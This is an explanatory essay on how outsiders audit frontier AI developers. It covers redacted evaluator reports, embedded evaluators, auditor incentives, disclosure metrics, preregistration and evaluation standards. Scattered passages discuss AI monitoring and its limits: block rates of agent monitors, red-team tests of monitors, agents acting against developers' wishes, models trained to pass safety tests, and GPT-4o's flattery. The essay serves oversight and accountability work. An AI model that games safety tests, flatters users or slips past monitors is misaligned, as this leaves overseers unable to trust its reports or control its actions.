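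Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details could speed up its competitors' work. This is a serious reason, since a public report on which research methods work best would help every rival, and the people most worried about rapid AI progress would regret that most. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and Anthropic decides where to make them. Nobody outside the arrangement can tell whether a given redaction was necessary.

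METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the private case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Because of this ambiguity, readers have to trust not only METR's honesty but also its interpretation, and no second group of experts can try a different one.

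Redaction can do less damage than this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that, except where it said otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. The report examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes, which a company can discuss without explaining how it trains better models. Research acceleration is harder to describe in public because evidence of how fast research is moving often reveals the methods behind it.

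An evaluator can at least see what a company redacts from its own report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare what the public would see with what the company had written.

The full evidence could also be shown to someone with legal authority. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena it, and credits the idea to Kelsey Piper. Legislators could then question METR's interpretation without publishing Anthropic's methods, though they would need their own experts to do it well.

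Anthropic also used its control over access midway through the study, when it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the answer would have been embarrassing. But the question was unusually suitable for an audit, because a company has records of where its computing power goes. An auditor could examine those records without a theory of AI risk, although people would argue about which projects count as safety work.

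### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, while that study was under way, Anthropic announced a longer-term arrangement in which six METR employees would work in its offices on company equipment. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, notes that they can also publish their conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto.

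A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of access | Close to that of an employee | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Control of publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
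| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | No right to delay mentioned in the announcement's main terms | OpenAI can request delays |
| Other evaluators | Less access and more limited rights to publish | All four work under the same general arrangement |

Anthropic's terms let one organisation look widely across the company's systems, so it may notice a problem it had not planned to look for. An evaluator with a fixed scope may have to stop at the limits of its assignment. OpenAI's four groups use different methods, so they are less likely to share the same blind spot, and the company would find it harder to charm or intimidate all of them. This helps more if their scopes overlap, because assessors who study separate subjects cannot check each other's work.

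Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but on different terms from METR's. The phrase "Anthropic works with independent evaluators" therefore covers several quite different levels of scrutiny.

The meaning of "narrow redaction" will depend on how the companies apply it. The terms for METR's November assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and Anthropic redacted heavily. That study began two months before the October announcement, so it may be a poor guide to the new arrangement. The next few reports will show how far the two companies use their right to redact.

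Delays can matter as much as redactions. METR published its review of Anthropic's August 14 risk report on November 5, 83 days later. The work took that long, and Anthropic did not impose a delay. A company moving at twice its old pace would make as much progress in 83 days as it used to make in five and a half months. If a review were delayed by even a few more weeks, it could be accurate but describe models that the company had already replaced.

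### What may employees tell an evaluator?

Formal access has little value if employees are afraid to talk. An outside evaluator may not know which records exist, which test employees stopped trusting, or which experiment worried them, and often learns this by talking to them.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

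The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides may be describing real events. An employee can have a legitimate reason to speak to an evaluator and still share something the company had a right to protect. A company can also apply a confidentiality rule more strictly to people who cause it trouble. The public accounts don't show which of these happened.

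Whoever is right, other OpenAI employees may now be reluctant to tell METR about problems. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving sensitive information, and that at least one of the three connects it with METR. If the rules are unclear, the safe choice is to say nothing, and neither METR nor the public would learn about the problem.

A written rule would reduce this risk. It could state which employees may speak to an evaluator, which secrets they must withhold, and whom to ask when they are unsure. It could also let the evaluator interview employees without a manager present, and protect employees from punishment for honest answers. Employees could then know before a conversation whether it was allowed, and OpenAI could still discipline someone who sent trade secrets to a competitor.

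### What happens when companies choose their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial there. The state required certain industrial plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

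The trial covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the usual system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed several rules together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

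Under the usual system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59 percent actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

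Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so dishonest auditors can't be the whole explanation. Honest reporting was bad for business under the old rules, and the new rules removed that risk.

The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each of them contributed. Particle pollution is also much easier to measure than AI risk. It has a standard unit, a legal limit and an instrument that a second technician can bring to the same chimney. The regulator could also punish a plant that exceeded the limit, which gave plants a reason to care about an accurate report. Frontier AI mostly lacks comparable units, limits, instruments and penalties.

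METR also differs from Gujarat's auditors in that it takes no fee from the companies it assesses and has repeatedly criticised them in public. Nobody has shown that it slants its findings. But it still faces the more general risk that an auditor will go easy on a company that can replace it. An AI company can withhold the next round of access, much as a company in Gujarat could withhold the next fee.

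Two of the remedies might also apply here. A body other than the developer could choose the evaluator, so that METR would not lose its next assignment over a critical report. A second evaluator could also repeat a random sample of the first evaluator's work, using the same unredacted evidence.

Random checks would be weaker in AI because there are so few audits. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and technicians have a 20 percent chance of repeating each one, the chance that they repeat at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. An evaluator that makes one serious misjudgment in its only report of the year would face only a 20 percent chance of having it checked. With so few reports, a second evaluator would do better to repeat the most important part of each one. Assigning evaluators at random is also less effective when there are few of them, because a company that could be assigned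 any of four qualified evaluators can try to stay on good terms with all four.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company accept embedded evaluators, and compared them to bank examiners. The daily arrangement is similar. In both cases, outsiders sit among the staff, see records as they appear and learn things that a visitor couldn't in a week.

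Karpf objected that bank supervisors have the law behind them. Gyges goes further, arguing that METR is too small and too closely connected to Anthropic to check it, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also suspects that the proposal is an attempt to evade real oversight. METR's public criticism of Anthropic in November makes that suspicion less plausible, but Anthropic could still ask the team to leave.

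METR also differs from bank examiners in a way that favours it, because it can publish its findings. Examiners normally keep theirs confidential and send them to a regulator, which can order changes. METR can't order changes, and publicity is nearly the only pressure it can apply, so a redaction weakens METR more than secrecy weakens an examiner. When METR publishes a report with the main evidence missing, no other body necessarily receives the rest.

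A closer equivalent would give the unredacted report to a public authority that could act on it. Several bills in the US Congress would move toward this, including one that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### Levels of assurance

Outsiders currently have trouble telling a shallow assessment from a deep one, since companies can describe either as independent. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposed a scale to show the difference. Its *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines the practice as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information.

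The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and has to trust much of what the company provides. At higher levels, the auditor sees more of the company, for longer, and relies less on its word. AAL-4 requires continuous verification that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. Governments might need that level of assurance before relying on an international agreement. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a general starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

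METR's study of Anthropic would probably fall in the lower half of this scale. It lasted eleven weeks and drew on unusually sensitive data, but METR depended on Anthropic's records, and Anthropic could refuse its requests. Labeling the study this way would have given readers information that the term "independent assessment" leaves out.

Finding people to do the work is one difficulty. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. (Hugging Face is itself in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.) The amount of work, at least, looks manageable. METR's study took 27.5 person-weeks (2.5 × 11). Two such studies a year at each of five developers would take 275 person-weeks, or about six people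 working full-time.

That estimate covers only one question about each company, and few people can answer it. They need to understand frontier training well enough to notice a misleading chart, and many people with that knowledge have worked for a frontier developer, hope to work for one, or have friends who do. METR is already part of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements. It also helps the European AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute, so an error in its methods could spread widely.

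Relying on a few evaluators also creates a security problem, because an organisation that sees several developers' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. METR has disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. Developers will cite incidents like these as a reason to withhold the additional information that higher assurance levels require.

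Access is also a weakness of the scale, because a company can decline an AAL-3 audit and advertise that it passed AAL-1. Publishing the level shows customers which one the company chose, but gives them no way to change it. The company may even benefit from the lower level if few people know what the numbers mean.

A scale could give false reassurance because a higher level means that the auditor looked more thoroughly, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the company's models are safer. A thorough audit can confirm that a developer followed its safety policy even if the policy sets the wrong standard. Cotra's point about the science also applies at every level. If a model's training has taught it to do well on safety tests, an auditor with complete access can verify the scores and still not know how the model will behave outside those tests.

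An audit report could reduce the confusion by stating, next to the level, exactly what claim the auditor checked, what evidence the auditor used, and what the result was. Readers can easily mistake "AAL-2 assured" for a safety rating, even when the auditor has only confirmed that a company described a dangerous model accurately. They would be much less likely to make that mistake if the report said "AAL-2: the company reported all 12 versions it tested."

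## Disclosure: what must be shown, and to whom

Few people will ever audit a frontier developer, and everyone else has to judge it by what it publishes. A developer can disclose the measure it used, the result, the reasoning behind its decision, and the changes it tried and rejected.

| What the developer discloses | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The measure: tasks, scoring rule and settings | Whether the test suits its purpose, and whether other people get the same score |
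| The result | How the system compares with others, and whether scores are rising |
| The reasoning | Whether the evidence supports the decision, and whether the company applied the same rule last time |
| The rejected changes | How much of a gain could be luck, and what the company gave up |

If the developer that kept change A publishes only its coding result, outsiders learn that the score rose by four points, but not that factual accuracy fell by two. If it also publishes the coding test, they can run it themselves. If it publishes its reasoning, they can see that coding got 70 percent of the weight. But they would learn about change B, which improved both abilities, only if the developer also listed the changes it rejected.

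Developers publish results with almost every release and often describe the measure, but they publish their reasoning much less often. Anthropic's risk reports are an exception, while OpenAI explained its decision on the GPT-4o update only after the update had gone wrong. Information about rejected changes comes mostly from open projects such as K2-Horizon, whose team reported scores for the text mixes it didn't use. The public learned how many variants Meta had tested on Chatbot Arena because outside researchers traced them. Kaplan noted that even some results, such as pretraining loss, rarely become public.

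### Anthropic's three measurements

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published figures about its own research process, along with methods that other developers could copy. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company wants the public to be almost as well informed about AI development as the developers are. Anthropic's proposal, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

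#### The share of research led by AI

Anthropic grades its research tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI collaborates with people, and at AL4 it leads, doing most of the work while a person gives high-level instructions and supervises.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the AL rating. By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

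Outsiders can't verify the grades. If Claude led 18 percent of the work and the grader wrongly counted a tenth of the rest as led by Claude, the reported figure would still be 26 percent. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean walkthrough of the proposal, concludes that a third party or another company's model would have to check the grader. Outside experts would only need to grade a random sample of 400 tasks to estimate the share led by AI to within about 4 percentage points.

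Even perfect grades would not resolve an objection that a commenter on Redwood Research's blog raised before Anthropic released these figures. The commenter objected that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes which work a company does. Suppose people lead 100 tasks, and AI makes it worthwhile to add 35 small experiments that it leads itself. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 percent, although people still do everything they did before. AI could also reach 26 percent by taking over about a quarter of the old work, which would matter more to anyone worried about losing human control of research.

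#### The oversight of agents

Anthropic reports what share of agents' actions pass through a monitor, how quickly the monitor reviews them, and how often it blocks an action or refers it to a person. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its busiest internal platform alone. Monitors covered all agent actions, according to 박, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. People read the 50 or so with the highest priority.

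In *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, 杨 cautions that the share of blocked decisions is not the rate of errors or dangerous behaviour. One blocked decision in 47,000 is about 21,000 per billion. If every block was justified, a monitor that catches 90 percent of dangerous actions would have missed about 2,300 per billion decisions, while one that catches only 10 percent would have missed about 189,000. The published rate would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how often the monitor catches known misbehaviour, ideally from a test in which an independent team tries to get past it.

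#### The allocation of computing power

Between July 13 and July 20, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than frontier training, so the figure doesn't measure its total effort on safety.

A single week is also a small sample. If safety projects use 6 of 100 units one week, and a large experiment using 40 of the others then ends, the safety share rises to 10 percent without any more safety work. The definition of "safety" also matters, since research that stops a model from cheating on programming tasks can make it a better programmer. 박 suggests that Anthropic publish its definitions along with the figures and let outsiders rerun its classification on a random sample.

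Anthropic calls computing power one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research and plans to have embedded evaluators monitor all three measurements. But in METR's autumn study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

### Does publishing a metric make its owner accountable?

A company that publishes a number gives its critics something definite to hold it to. The company becomes accountable only if outsiders can interpret the number, the company can't choose which number to publish after seeing the results, and someone can act on what is published.

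Disclosed figures can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's compute figures included a second number, 12 percent, which 박 and 杨 both take to be the share of computing power that went to safety within AI-led research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-led research made up 12 percent of all AI research computing. The first reading would mean that AI-led projects give safety twice the average share, while under the second the number doesn't measure safety work at all.

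Specialists can do better when they have more to work with. METR published its estimate that AI had caused about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that the true share was below half. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and that extra computing power also speeds up progress. Tadepalli used Redwood Research's formula:

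software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If labour and computing power both double, the pace of progress doubles. If labour alone doubles, progress is only 1.46 times as fast, so AI's help to researchers accounts for 46 percent of the increase. METR might answer that AI should get some credit for the computing power too, if Anthropic bought it because AI had made it more useful. Readers can follow this disagreement because the estimate is public, but to settle it they would need a record of how much computing power Anthropic had for experiments.

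Companies can easily choose a metric after seeing the results. In 2026 Anthropic described AI's contribution to its research through a survey of productivity, the amount of code its staff merged, and then the share of tasks that AI leads. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. That is a good reason to publish internal data, and the share of tasks AI leads is more informative than the amount of code merged. But a company that can switch measures can also stop reporting one that has become embarrassing. Even when the data are fixed, the choice of method can change the result a lot. METR's estimates of the acceleration ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times, as Lorica notes. METR published the whole range, but a company with something to sell could have published only one end of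 it.

Nobody outside Anthropic can require it to raise the safety share from 6 percent to 10. Employees can complain, and journalists can compare the figure with next year's if Anthropic publishes one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* calls transparency a "weak governance instrument" but a precondition for stronger ones. For example, a legislator who wants to set a minimum share for safety first needs to know what the share is now and how companies count it.

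### Registering tests in advance

Medical researchers register clinical trials before starting them, so that they can't quietly replace the outcome they planned to measure with one that turned out better. Before testing a model, an AI developer could similarly file a dated plan with an outside body. The plan would list the tests, the settings, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the result that would count as an improvement. The developer would then report every result from the planned tests, including the bad ones.

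The benefit comes from reporting every test result. Suppose a change has no real effect and the developer runs 20 unrelated tests, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a false gain. The chance of at least one false gain is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A reader who sees only that gain will think the model improved, but would suspect luck after seeing all 20 results.

Registering a plan would have helped in some of the cases described earlier. If Meta had needed to name its Arena candidate in advance, it could not have picked the best of 27. If Anthropic had written down how it would follow up on its staff survey, someone might have noticed that it was going to question only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. Registration would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no test for it.

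Developers might object that a plan reveals what they are working on. They could keep the plan secret and publish only its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. When they later release the plan, anyone can recompute the code and see whether the text has changed.

A developer could still cheat by running the tests first and registering only those that went well, or by registering ten different plans and revealing one. The outside body would therefore have to count the plans, and an evaluator inside the company could compare their dates with the testing logs. Developers would also need to be free to run tests they hadn't planned, since new models often behave in unexpected ways. They could report the results of these tests separately as exploratory, and readers would trust them less until someone repeated the tests.

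### Publishing questions or publishing procedures

A benchmark maker could try to earn trust by publishing everything, including the questions. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang argue that this ruins the test, whereas publishing the procedures behind it makes it better. They describe how a benchmark's validity, its ability to separate the best systems, changes from one period to the next:

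next period's validity = (1 − *δ*) × current validity + *A*

*δ* is the fraction of validity lost as models improve and developers learn the test, and *A* is the validity that new questions add. Publishing live questions raises *δ* because they end up in training data and developers tune their models to them. Publishing the benchmark's procedures makes its maker easier to hold to account. Esposito and Zhang assume that this accountability leads to better new questions and so raises *A*.

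Suppose a benchmark has a validity of 20 points. Each year it loses 20 percent of that and gains 4 points from new questions, so it stays at 20. If publishing the live questions raises the annual loss to 60 percent, validity falls to 12 after a year. If the maker instead keeps the questions secret but publishes its procedures, and this raises the annual gain to 6 points, validity rises to 22 after a year.

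Esposito and Zhang use "procedures" to mean who governs the benchmark, how its maker chooses question writers and checks for contamination, and when the maker retires old questions. They also want regulators that rely on benchmarks to require disclosure of how difficult the questions are, what qualifications and pay the writers of the hardest ones had, and when the maker last substantially updated the benchmark.

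The direction of both effects is an assumption of the model, so the model can't count as evidence for either effect. Publishing procedures may also do some damage, because a detailed account could reveal a test's format and scoring rule, and Esposito and Zhang recognise that developers can tune a system to either. But when questions are secret, fewer people can find mistakes in them. FutureHouse was able to report wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions. A benchmark maker could recover much of this scrutiny by publishing questions once it retires them and letting a few outside experts inspect those still in use in confidence.

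### Would disclosure help rivals?

Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to avoid helping other developers, but how much a disclosure helps them depends on what it contains. A rival would gain little from learning that Anthropic spends 6 percent of its research computing on safety, but far more from a list of failed experiments. Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes to find 20 that helped, so anyone with the full list could skip the other 680 or so. Failed experiments are therefore the hardest thing to get companies to publish, and the companies have a real argument for keeping them secret.

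But readers often need only the number of rejected changes. Someone who knew that Meta had tested 27 variants could estimate how much luck had inflated the best score without knowing how any variant worked. Totals like this protect a company's methods but leave outsiders dependent on how the company defines its categories, as with Anthropic's definition of safety work.

A company could also publish the details after a delay. After six months, a training method may no longer give it much advantage. But by then the company may have built a new model based on a decision that outsiders are only starting to examine. Delay works well for a benchmark's old questions or a failed experiment, but badly for a warning about a model already in use.

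The most sensitive material could go only to people with a duty to keep it confidential. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes tracking measures such as how researchers divide their time, suggests sharing some of them only with governments or outside auditors. These readers can reach different conclusions from the public. METR, which had access to the private version of Anthropic's August report, found it plausible that the company had already crossed a threshold that the public version described as not yet met. The public must take such readers' word for what they conclude, so this arrangement works best when those readers can order the company to act.

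### What companies publish when they can choose

Since 2023 the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored major developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main models and how they built them. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

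Stanford University (2025) reports that IBM came first in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and that the 13 companies fell into three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Meta's Llama 2 topped the first edition and that the lowest of the ten companies scored 12. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025.

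Some of the decline may come from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that the 2025 edition revised the original indicators for the first time and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The people who design a transparency index also choose what counts as progress, and harder questions can lower the scores of companies that haven't changed.

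Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* covers seven companies that submitted their own reports and six, including Anthropic, whose reports the team prepared. In 2024, developers that wrote reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so companies that leave the work to the team may score lower than they could.

Who a company sells to seems to affect how much it discloses. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell only to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest, and they scored about five times as many points on questions about the resources used to build a model. This may be because business customers insist on knowing where training data came from before they sign a contract. But there were only four such companies, and the index records whether a company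 disclosed something, not whether the disclosure was accurate.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union now require some disclosure whether or not customers ask for it. California sets the duties in a statute, SB 53. The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and developers can show that they comply by following a detailed, voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Who receives it | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
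|---|---|---|
| The public | A safety framework from large developers; a report with each new frontier model, which for large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | A summary of the training content; summaries of the safety framework and model report where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Public authorities | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company; reports of critical safety incidents | The full safety framework and model report for models with systemic risk; reports of serious incidents; technical documents on request |

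The European code requires companies to disclose more of their reasoning. In a model report, a developer must justify its judgment that the risks are acceptable and describe conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

SB 53 requires more public disclosure. A large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets, but it must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for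 a company large enough to face the strictest rules.

These duties concern severe risks, and the developer still chooses most of the tests. Under either system, a company could privately try 27 chatbots on a leaderboard and advertise the best score without telling the public about the other 26.

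## Shared evaluation standards and the law behind them

Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of solving any problem on a coding benchmark each time it tries. A developer that allows one attempt per problem will report a score of about 40 percent, while one that allows five, and counts a problem as solved if any attempt works, will report about 92 percent (1 − 0.6⁵). The laws of California and the EU leave most such choices to the developer, so both could honestly publish their scores under either.

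An evaluation standard, a written procedure for testing and reporting that several parties agree to follow, could set the number of attempts in advance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, defines a documentary standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process". Abdu and Jacobs (2026) stress in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that a standard in this sense rests on consensus among people who know the subject, usually with the approval of a recognised body.

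People often use the word "standard" for other things:

- A popular benchmark is a test that many people happen to use. Its makers need nobody's agreement, and each developer may run it differently.
- A company policy binds the company that wrote it, which can usually rewrite it alone.
- A legal rule applies to people who never agreed to it. It may rely on a standard, as drink-driving laws do for testing breathalysers.

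### When the government ran the test

In 1966 a committee chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs told the US government that research on machine translation had produced little of use. Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition as a field that drew money but did little science. Both subjects went for long periods with little government funding. When DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, returned to speech in the mid-1980s, its programme manager Charles Wayne made common tests, run by NIST, central to the work.

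DARPA chose the task. For one early set of recordings, people read aloud sentences about naval ships, drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Every team received the same recordings for training, while NIST held back others for the test. On a set date, NIST sent out the test recordings, and the teams returned their systems' transcripts. NIST scored all the transcripts with the same software, and the teams then met to compare results and explain their methods.

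The main metric was word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

The tests made it hard to win funding with an impressive demonstration alone. A team could show that its method beat a rival's on recordings neither had seen, and good methods spread quickly because the teams had to describe them. As error rates fell, DARPA moved on to harder material, including newspaper articles, news broadcasts and telephone calls.

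This also held teams accountable, because a team with poor results had to explain them to people who understood the work and to a funder that could stop paying. Outsiders had much less influence over DARPA itself, whose military interests help explain why so much early effort went into sentences about ships.

The metric also narrowed the research. It counts every word equally, so if someone says "do not send the ship to the port before Tuesday", a system that drops the first "the" has the same 10 percent error rate as one that drops "not". In a 1996 paper titled *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, the speech researchers Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan argued that a new approach often does worse than a mature one at first, so a field that rewards only lower error rates may abandon it too early. A keep-or-revert loop has the same weakness because it discards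 changes that don't immediately improve the score.

NIST later tested products that companies were already selling. Whittlestone and Clark describe its 2019 study of more than a hundred face recognition systems, which found that accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. A year earlier, the independent Gender Shades project had built on a NIST dataset and method to find such differences in commercial systems, and IBM had updated its system in response. Public measurement can therefore give critics datasets and methods for their own tests, as well as results.

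### Who writes the standards now

| Body | What it produces | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Guidelines and its own tests of models | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | Standards to support the EU AI Act | The law presumes that companies following an officially listed standard meet the duties it covers |
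| ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI | Voluntary, though outside auditors can certify compliance |
| The international network of government AI institutes | Joint tests and shared methods | None over companies |
| The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators | AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations | Depends on evaluators and developers accepting it |

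CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it and described the centre as "pro-innovation, pro-science". Abdu and Jacobs observe that the bodies responsible for AI standards now treat developing evaluations as one of their main jobs.

NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, AI 800-2, groups its advice into three stages: choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose of the evaluation, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Evaluators who follow it should be able to explain why the test fits the question, how they ran it, and how uncertain the score is.

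The draft would help readers find out whether a score of 92 percent came from one attempt or five, but it does not name a benchmark that every developer must run or a score that a model must reach. Two developers could follow it faithfully, choose different tests, and publish scores that readers can't compare.

### Do evaluations move power to companies?

Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI evaluations have borrowed the authority of standards without earning it. Their argument has four steps:

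1. Standards have authority because experts and affected groups agree on them through an established procedure.
2. Companies and officials describe AI evaluations in similar language, as neutral and expert measurements.
3. Most AI evaluations have gone through no such procedure. Their makers often work alone and pay little attention to conflicts of interest.
4. When policymakers rely on these evaluations anyway, they hand policy decisions to whoever designed them, often the companies whose products are under test.

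In other technical fields, people normally agree on what a product must do and then test whether it does it. In AI, the tests have come first and taken the place of that agreement. OpenAI, for example, presents its own evaluations as evidence of its leadership on child safety, bias and elections. To test a chatbot for election misinformation, someone must decide which claims are misleading and how serious each one is. If a company reports the result as a technical score, people can mistake its expertise in AI for expertise in elections.

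The evidence for the second step is mostly public statements by companies and officials. It shows how they talk about evaluations, but it can't show how often that talk changed a regulator's decision. Abdu and Jacobs cite testimony in which Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and asked for funding to improve it. They interpret the testimony as a case for delaying regulation and keeping industry expertise at the centre. But public money for measurement could also build expertise outside the companies, as Whittlestone and Clark recommended.

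European law provides firmer evidence for the fourth step. Eriksson and colleagues list the parts of the AI Act that depend on benchmarks, including its rules on the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. The Act therefore relies on tests that they describe as "far from standardised".

#### The developers' knowledge

Developers can reply that nobody else knows their models well enough. A committee without developers might approve a test that the next model passes as soon as it is released.

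This is a good reason to consult developers, but not to let them choose the goals. A developer may know best how to make a model attempt a medical task, while doctors and patients know more about which mistakes matter. Whittlestone and Clark suggest that governments set the objectives, keep the core datasets and tools, and pay outsiders for some of the technical work. DARPA's speech programme divided the work in a similar way, with teams building the systems and NIST holding the test recordings and calculating the scores.

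Companies are already heavily represented in formal standard-setting. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55 percent of the 143 members of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies. Membership is an imperfect measure of influence, since committees work by consensus and some consultants may have no large AI client. But the work takes years, and a company can pay its employees to attend while a small charity often can't.

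Abdu and Jacobs therefore doubt that making AI evaluations more like standards would be enough. Companies have shaped standards in other industries by funding the research behind them or by pushing for complicated requirements that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Abdu and Jacobs want people to agree on the public goal before designing the test, through a procedure that represents the people the system affects. Choosing which harms to count would still be political, but people could argue about it openly.

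### What gives a standard force

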